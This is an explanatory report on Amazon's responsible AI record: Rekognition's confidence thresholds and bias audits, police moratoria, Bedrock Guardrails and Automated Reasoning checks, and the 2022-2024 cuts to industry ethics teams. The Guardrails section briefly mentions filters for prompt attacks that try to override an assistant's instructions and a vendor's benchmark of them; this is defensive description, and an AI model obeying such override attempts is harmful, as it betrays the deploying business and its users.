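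Amazon's advice on Rekognition's confidence threshold kept changing. POGO's *About-Face*, a timeline by the Project On Government Oversight, describes an Amazon blog post with a police customer that used 85%. After the ACLU's test, a spokesperson recommended at least 95%, and a blog post the same day recommended 99%.

One police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, ignored the threshold. It told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Its system showed the five closest faces for each search, however poor the matches were. In the example above, 700 of the 1,000 people aren't in the database, so officers would see 3,500 wrong faces from those searches alone. Amazon had worked with the office on how to use the system,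 and defended it by saying that people reviewed every lead. Human review reduces the danger, but Amazon had just told police to combine it with the 99% threshold.

### The 2019 audit

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested how accurately Rekognition classifies faces as male or female. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had already run a similar audit of IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++ in 2017. The test set had photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen for a fairly even balance of gender and skin type. The researchers counted each service's wrong answers, leaving out faces it failed to detect.

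In August 2018 they repeated the test and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. The error rates for the three large American companies were:

| Group | Amazon | IBM | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 31.4% | 17.0% | 1.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 7.1% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

IBM's and Microsoft's systems had also done badly on darker-skinned women in 2017, with error rates of 34.7% and 20.8%. Both companies released new versions within about seven months of receiving the first audit. Microsoft's improvement shows that a company that decided to fix the problem could largely do so, at least on this test.

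### Amazon's objections and the researchers' answers

Matt Wood, now the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, called the audit misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He mainly objected that the researchers had tested the wrong task. He argued that classification and matching use different technology and training data, so errors in one are a poor guide to errors in the other.

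AI researchers answered in an open letter, which VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* describes. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon. They wrote that many researchers consider the tasks closely related, and that developers can use facial recognition data to train classifiers. Bias in one system is therefore a reason to worry about the other. Buolamwini added that police can use a gender label to narrow a search.

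Wood was right that 31% is not Rekognition's false match rate. But the researchers' general worry turned out to be justified. Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The institute did not test Rekognition, so the study doesn't settle how biased Amazon's matching was.

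Wood also objected that the audit did not state a confidence threshold and used a version of Rekognition from before a major update in November 2018. Buolamwini replied that customers often keep default settings and old versions, and that software can be confident and wrong. The threshold can also greatly change the measured error rate. IBM replicated the audit and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the original, because it counted only answers with at least 99% confidence. This method is fair for a product that gives no answer when it is unsure, but not for a product that labels every face.

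Amazon's own tests were more favourable. On 12,000 photos, evenly divided between men and women from six ethnic groups, Amazon found no significant differences in how accurately the new version classified gender. It also compared photos of parliamentarians with a million other faces and got no false matches at a 99% threshold. But Wood's post doesn't give the number of correct matches the software missed at that threshold. Any system can avoid false matches if the threshold is high enough, so the result means little without that number.

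### Three different withdrawals

After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, protests against police violence spread across the US. In June, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all restricted facial recognition within days of one another. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and analysis. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law regulated it. Amazon stopped police use for one year but kept selling Rekognition to other customers, including groups that look for missing children and victims of trafficking.

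In May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice" (Reuters, 2021, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*). Congress has still not passed a law. On 25 September 2026, legislators reintroduced a bill that would stop federal agencies from acquiring facial recognition systems and withhold some grants from states without matching bans (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*).

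The moratorium is narrower than Amazon's first announcement suggested. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of the service's terms. By 26 June 2020, about two weeks after the announcement, the terms limited the moratorium to face comparison by police in criminal investigations. The current terms also exempt searches for missing people.

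In January 2024 a US Justice Department document showed that the FBI was using Rekognition in a project to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images. Amazon said nothing in the document showed a breach of its moratorium, which is true, since Rekognition has many functions that don't involve faces. But when Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, Amazon referred only to "police departments". According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*, a former employee, Charles Forrest, has also alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition's facial recognition to UK police, though Amazon says it has kept its promise.

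The moratorium does not cover military use. In November 2026 The Guardian reported, citing leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photos of Palestinians to Amazon's servers to use Rekognition on them. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* adds that the military declined to comment on its contracts and that AWS said it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud.

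That answer makes Amazon's rules look difficult to enforce. AWS says it will suspend customers who violate its terms, and it requires police who use Rekognition in criminal investigations to disclose this publicly. Amazon bills for each use of the face comparison function, so it can presumably tell whether a police force uses it. But Amazon can't easily tell what the force uses it for without looking at the customer's data, so it has to rely heavily on disclosures, complaints and journalists.

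### Service cards, staff and certification

In November 2022 AWS began publishing AI service cards, short documents that explain what a service is for, how AWS tested it and where it is likely to fail. The first three covered speech transcription, Rekognition's face matching and a tool that reads identity documents. Amazon later published cards for its Nova language models too.

The cards address one of the main problems in the Rekognition dispute, customers' lack of guidance on how accuracy varied with the threshold, the photo and the person in it. They include results for different demographic groups. But Amazon chooses the tests and writes the cards, so they do not replace an outside audit.

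AWS also employs scientists who work full time on fairness and safety, and specialists who advise customers. In November 2024 it announced that it had become the first major cloud provider certified under ISO 42001, the management standard that IBM uses for Granite. The first certificate covered Bedrock, the Q Business assistant, and services for reading documents and transcribing speech, but not Rekognition.

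### Who decides

Amazon's structure is decentralized. The leaders of each service are largely responsible for its risks, with help from responsible AI staff, lawyers and security teams. Amazon has not described any central body like Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. As in Microsoft's product teams, the people who know a product best also want to launch it. Decentralization also lets one part of Amazon weaken its own safeguards without affecting the others, as when its streaming service Twitch cut responsible AI staff in 2023.

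Authority over Amazon's own models has become more concentrated since Peter DeSantis took charge of them in December 2025. Under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, senior leaders make the final decision on whether a model is safe enough. DeSantis probably has a large say in that decision, though he is also the executive with the most to gain from a successful model. It is unclear how many of the post-training jobs Amazon cut in 2026 involved safety.

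### How Bedrock Guardrails works

For most customers, the practical side of Amazon's responsible AI work is Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters that AWS made generally available in April 2024. Suppose a bank puts them around an assistant for its customers. A request goes through three stages:

1. **Input check.** Filters look for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, criminal activity and attempts to override the assistant's instructions. The bank can add banned words, personal data such as card numbers, and topics it describes in a sentence, such as investment advice. If a filter blocks the request, the user gets a prepared message and the bank doesn't pay for a model call.
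2. **Model call.** The model writes an answer.
3. **Output check.** Most of the same filters examine the answer and can block it or mask personal data. A grounding check can also score how well the bank's documents support the answer.

Each content filter rates the confidence that text is harmful as none, low, medium or high. The bank sets the strength of each filter. At the strongest setting, a filter blocks text rated low or above, and at the weakest it blocks only text rated high. A stronger setting catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless requests. This is the same trade-off as in face matching, where a lower threshold finds more true matches but also wrongly flags more innocent people.

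Amazon says Guardrails blocks up to 88% of harmful content, a maximum that gives little indication of typical results. In May 2025, Lakera, a security company that sells a competing filter, scored Guardrails at 89.2% and its own product at 95.2% on its own test of prompt attacks. Even a fairly accurate filter can frustrate users by blocking harmless requests. If a filter were right about 89% of attacks and 89% of harmless requests, and 1% of 100,000 requests were attacks, it would block 890 attacks and 10,890 harmless requests. A customer who gets complaints about this has a good reason to weaken the filter.

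### Checking an answer with logic

Automated Reasoning checks, which Amazon made generally available in August 2025, test whether an answer follows from a written policy. They use a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. Amazon had used solvers for years to check whether the access rules for cloud storage could let in outsiders.

Suppose an employer's policy gives 16 weeks of parental leave to full-time employees with at least 12 months' service, and six weeks to everyone else. A language model turns the text into variables and rules, which the employer should check:

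**(full-time AND months ≥ 12) → weeks = 16**

**NOT (full-time AND months ≥ 12) → weeks = 6**

An employee writes, "I work full time and started ten months ago. How much leave do I get?" The assistant answers, "16 weeks." Language models translate this exchange into two facts, full-time = true and months = 10, and one claim, weeks = 16. The solver then tests the claim and its opposite against the rules and facts:

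| Can the claim be true? | Can its opposite be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Valid |
| No | Yes | Invalid |
| Yes | Yes | Satisfiable: it depends on missing facts |
| No | No | Impossible: the rules or facts contradict each other |

The second rule requires six weeks for an employee with ten months' service, so the claim is invalid. The assistant can use this result to correct its answer. If the employee had not mentioned a start date, the result would be "satisfiable", and the assistant should ask for one.

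The solver's logic is reliable, but the translation it works from may contain errors. If a model turned "at least 12 months" into "more than 12 months", the solver would reject a correct answer for someone with exactly 12 months. Amazon therefore lets customers inspect the rules and write test questions. When checking an answer, the system makes several translations and compares them, and the customer sets how many must agree. Requiring more agreement reduces errors but leaves more answers without a verdict.

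Amazon advertises up to 99% accuracy for these checks. Its researchers reported in 2025 that the method almost never certified an invalid answer as valid. Customers also need to know how many correct answers it certifies, because a checker can avoid false approvals by rarely certifying anything. Nobody outside Amazon seems to have published a comparable measurement. The result would depend a lot on the policy, because rules about dates and amounts are much easier to write as logic than a rule such as "managers should be reasonable".

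The checks also ignore claims that the policy's variables don't cover. If the assistant added that the company pays for childcare, the solver couldn't test that claim against the leave policy. The checks only report their findings, leaving the customer's software to block an answer, rewrite it or show it anyway.

### What Amazon leaves to its customers

This flexibility is useful because a hospital and a games company need different filters, but it repeats a weakness of Rekognition. Amazon recommended that police use a 99% threshold, but it set the default at 80%, and one customer used no threshold at all. Bedrock customers can likewise choose weak filters or attach no guardrail, which leaves them relying mainly on the model's own training.

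Since 2025, a company's administrators have been able to reject any Bedrock request that doesn't use an approved guardrail. This protects well against careless teams, but not against a company that doesn't want filters. Customers can also send text from models outside Bedrock through Guardrails, so a company that runs Ergo on its own servers can use Amazon's filters if it connects them itself.

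## How responsible AI teams are organized, and the cuts of 2022 to 2024

Amazon makes the leaders of each service responsible for its risks, while Microsoft also has a central office that writes rules for the whole company. Most large technology companies combine several such arrangements. Between 2022 and 2024, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's Twitch closed or broke up teams that worked on responsible AI.

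### Five designs

| Design | Information it gets | What it can block | Who usually pays | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central policy office | Forms and cases from product teams | A release, if the company requires its approval and no executive overrules it | Head office | It learns of problems late, or writes rules that engineers can't apply |
| Specialists in product teams | Plans, data and test results from the start | Only what they can persuade the product manager to stop | The product's own budget | Their careers depend on the launch |
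| Hub with local leads | Hard cases, when the leads pass them on | Hard cases, if it has the authority | Head office and the business units | Busy leads pass on too little |
| Research group | Whatever data and models it can get, often after release | Nothing directly | A research budget | Product teams ignore its findings, or the company objects to publishing them |
| Advisory board | Cases that managers choose to send | Nothing, because it only recommends | Head office; members often have other jobs | Managers don't ask, or don't follow the advice |

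A central office depends on other departments for information. Professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) described compliance teams that had little contact with operations, and departments that wanted another department to keep the records.

A central team with local leads, such as IBM's ethics board and its representatives, should get better information. But *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) assessed several semi-independent business units and found that central teams often supplied toolkits and training without requiring anyone to use them. Local teams also interpreted the same principles differently. They were more likely to use a tool if it was built into software they already used.

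Research groups can embarrass their employer. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI research, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper criticising large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later the company put its responsible AI researchers under one vice president, Marian Croak, who reported to Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, according to Fortune (2021). Dean had publicly defended Google's handling of the paper.

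Advisory boards have the least power. *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025) lists their usual duties, which include updating principles, reviewing projects, investigating complaints and making recommendations, but not stopping a product. In 2019 Google cancelled a new outside board little more than a week after announcing it, because employees objected to one of the members.

### What the companies cut

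In June 2022, Meta announced that it would move much of its AI work into product groups because the central organization had struggled to integrate its work deeply into products (Meta, 2022). The Responsible AI group joined the Social Impact team.

Three months later Meta disbanded a separate Responsible Innovation team, which dated from 2018 and had about two dozen engineers and ethicists. According to PC Gamer, the team had, for example, advised Facebook Dating not to offer a race filter. Meta said most members would do similar work in "more issue-specific teams", according to Android Central's *Meta is disbanding the team responsible for making its products more ethical*. Fortune (2022) adds that Meta didn't guarantee all of them jobs.

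Twitter cut its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk laid off Rumman Chowdhury, the team's leader, and all but one of its 18 members, according to a Washington Post article that Prasashan reposted. The team had offered prizes to outsiders who found bias in Twitter's algorithms.

In March 2023 Twitch laid off all of the "handful" of people in a responsible AI team it had set up the year before, as part of a cut of about 400 of its 2,500 jobs (16%). Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023) reports that Twitch also cut about 15% of the staff who monitored abuse, close to the company-wide rate. Twitch made every team that worked on AI products accountable for bias, according to Creatori di Futuro's *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*, a repost of a Financial Times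 article.

In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had also split up its Responsible AI team. Most members went to the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would keep working on responsible AI but didn't say how many people the team had.

In January 2024, Google reorganized its Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI principles. The team had about 30 people and had carried out more than 500 reviews the year before, including one of the Bard chatbot, according to Best of AI. Its founder, Jen Gennai, left her role, and Google moved 90% of the team to trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. There is no sign that Google laid anyone off in this reorganization. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but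 gave no details, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its largest, in 2020. The Office of Responsible AI wrote rules, which the team helped designers apply. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a former employee who said that people would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team's tools included Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagine how a product might hurt people.

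In 2022 the team tested Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E model. A prompt containing just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. The team wrote a memo suggesting, among other things, that Microsoft block the names of living artists and create a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that the company did neither before it launched the tool in several test countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, but it didn't say what it had changed, so both accounts may be true.

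Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in October 2022. In a recorded meeting, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, said pressure from Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very very high". An employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, and he declined. He said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, with more of the work happening inside product teams. On 6 March 2023, he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

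The recording is unusually direct evidence that speed was a motive, and it shows that the pressure to move quickly existed before ChatGPT came out at the end of November. Meta made its cut even earlier, in September, so alarm over ChatGPT can't explain all of the cuts.

Microsoft denied that it had broadly reduced its investment in responsible AI. In a statement included in Battelle Media's *AI Sausage-Making and Unconsidered Consequences* (2023), it said hundreds of people worked on these issues across the company, some in new dedicated teams that had grown significantly. A spokesman told The Washington Post that fewer than ten people had lost their jobs. That number fits the seven who remained in March but leaves out roughly 23 others, most of whom Microsoft had already moved elsewhere.

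Microsoft's figures support the claim of growth. In May 2023 Natasha Crampton, who leads the Office of Responsible AI, wrote that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. By the end of the year Microsoft counted more than 400, over half of them full time. But the employees' complaint was specifically about the work of turning principles into product design, and the headcount doesn't show whether anyone else took over that work.

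### What the workers told researchers

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at large companies with offices in California and attended meetings of ethics staff. Most interviewees had formal responsibility for ethics, and nearly all said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. They often disagreed about whether to report to an executive focused on internal matters, such as the chief technical officer, or one who deals with outsiders, such as the chief lawyer. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. The researchers worried that companies would reduce ethics to whatever fitted their existing faith in talent, technical fixes and the market.

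For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the US, at 19 organizations. Fourteen worked on responsible AI individually rather than in a team, and 11 did it on top of their official jobs. Most said their organizations acted only when journalists or regulators pushed them. Some staff used the fear of exposure, asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out.

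The researchers also ran a workshop with 13 small groups. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from employees to board members, to have the power to veto an AI system without being overruled. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) calls for a similar power and compares it to a rocket launch, where one station's "no-go" stops the countdown. It also discusses whether a refusal would hold if competitors carried on.

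Such a rule would block many safe products. If ten reviewers each wrongly and independently objected to 5% of safe products, at least one would object to about 40% of them. A company might more readily accept a veto held by one well-informed office, with a public record of every time an executive overrules it.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, all but four of them focused on responsible AI. Few had anything close to a veto. Product managers controlled the time and money for fixes, and teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when changes were expensive. Engineers who received tools for measuring fairness asked whether they needed to score 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that the work depended on, and one intern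 had three bosses in three months.

These workers had no authority, so they had to persuade people. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This worked best with teams that already cared, so how much scrutiny a product got depended partly on who was building it. Another left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if they reacted badly.

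Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who talked may have been unusually frustrated, or the people with the worst experiences may have stayed silent. Interviews like these are good for learning how a company loses or ignores advice, but not how often this happens. A survey cited in the study gives some idea of the frequency, since 80% of the auditors surveyed had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

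### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) surveyed product managers, whom ethics staff have to persuade. Where leaders were committed to responsible AI, the odds that a manager took each of several responsible AI steps were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high as without such support. If 40% of managers would take a step without that support, those ratios imply that 56% to 75% would take it with support. The survey can't prove that leaders caused the difference, since careful companies may also choose careful leaders. But the result fits what the interviewed workers said about needing leaders' support.

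The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published up to August 2025. It found that companies had created more specialist jobs and that fairness tests and documentation had become more routine. In one study it cites, 26 people interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 thought their field had begun to take ethics more seriously. But more than 120 of the papers reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development, and the newest studies still reported understaffing and short deadlines.

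Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, though its conclusions do not reflect well on employers. A bigger limitation is that 106 of the studies used interviews and only two were controlled experiments. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, so the review gives little guidance on companies such as LG, Naver or NTT.

### Did the work shrink or move?

Meta, Microsoft and Google moved most of their responsible AI staff to other teams, while Twitter and Twitch largely ended the work. In March 2023 the Financial Times put the number of staff affected across the industry in the dozens, a tiny share of the jobs technology companies were cutting.

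Moving specialists into product teams can improve their work. The specialists Ali and colleagues interviewed had better experiences when they joined a project at the idea stage. Even Chowdhury told The Washington Post that closer integration could have advantages if companies were serious about it. But it also makes specialists less independent, because they may end up working for the manager whose launch they want to delay.

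A separate team doesn't guarantee independence either. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* excerpts a New York Times article reporting that two Google reviewers tried to stop the launch of a chatbot in March 2023. According to the newspaper, Gennai, who led their team, removed the recommendation from their risk assessment and played down the dangers. Gennai said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added other risks, and that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experimental product went ahead. Google launched Bard that month, while the team was still intact.

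Google had also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reports, and some Meta employees were pressing for faster approvals. Changes like these could weaken safety work more than a small layoff, without anyone losing a job. Four measures would help to show whether that happened:

| Measure | Sign that safety work has shrunk | What is public |
|---|---|---|
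| Veto use | Reviewers stop fewer risky products, or executives overrule them more often | Microsoft publishes numbers of cases, but not of refusals |
| Reporting line | Product managers decide reviewers' pay and promotion | Google's team stayed in its global affairs division; many at Microsoft and Meta moved to product groups |
| Budget | Less money or staff time for each product | Some headcounts from Microsoft, but no budgets |
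| Release delays | Reviews get shorter and postpone fewer launches | Occasional leaks |

None of these is enough alone. A fall in vetoes could mean that executives ignore reviewers, or that teams now fix problems before the review. Staff numbers also need to be compared with the number of products those staff have to review.

Outside graders mostly see written rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI 75% for explaining how it decides whether to release a model and 0% for having a management risk committee. Under those rules, the chief executive or a delegate can accept any remaining risk, but the grades don't show how often that happens.

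Since 2024 some companies have changed the reviews themselves. In February 2025 Google revised the principles that its reviewers apply, dropping its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. In May NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, and in October Meta laid off some of its risk review staff. Microsoft has also automated its risk ratings. Automation can free experts for the hardest cases, but only if the software flags those cases. Companies could test this by having experts recheck a random sample of the products the software approved, and publishing how many the experts would have stopped.
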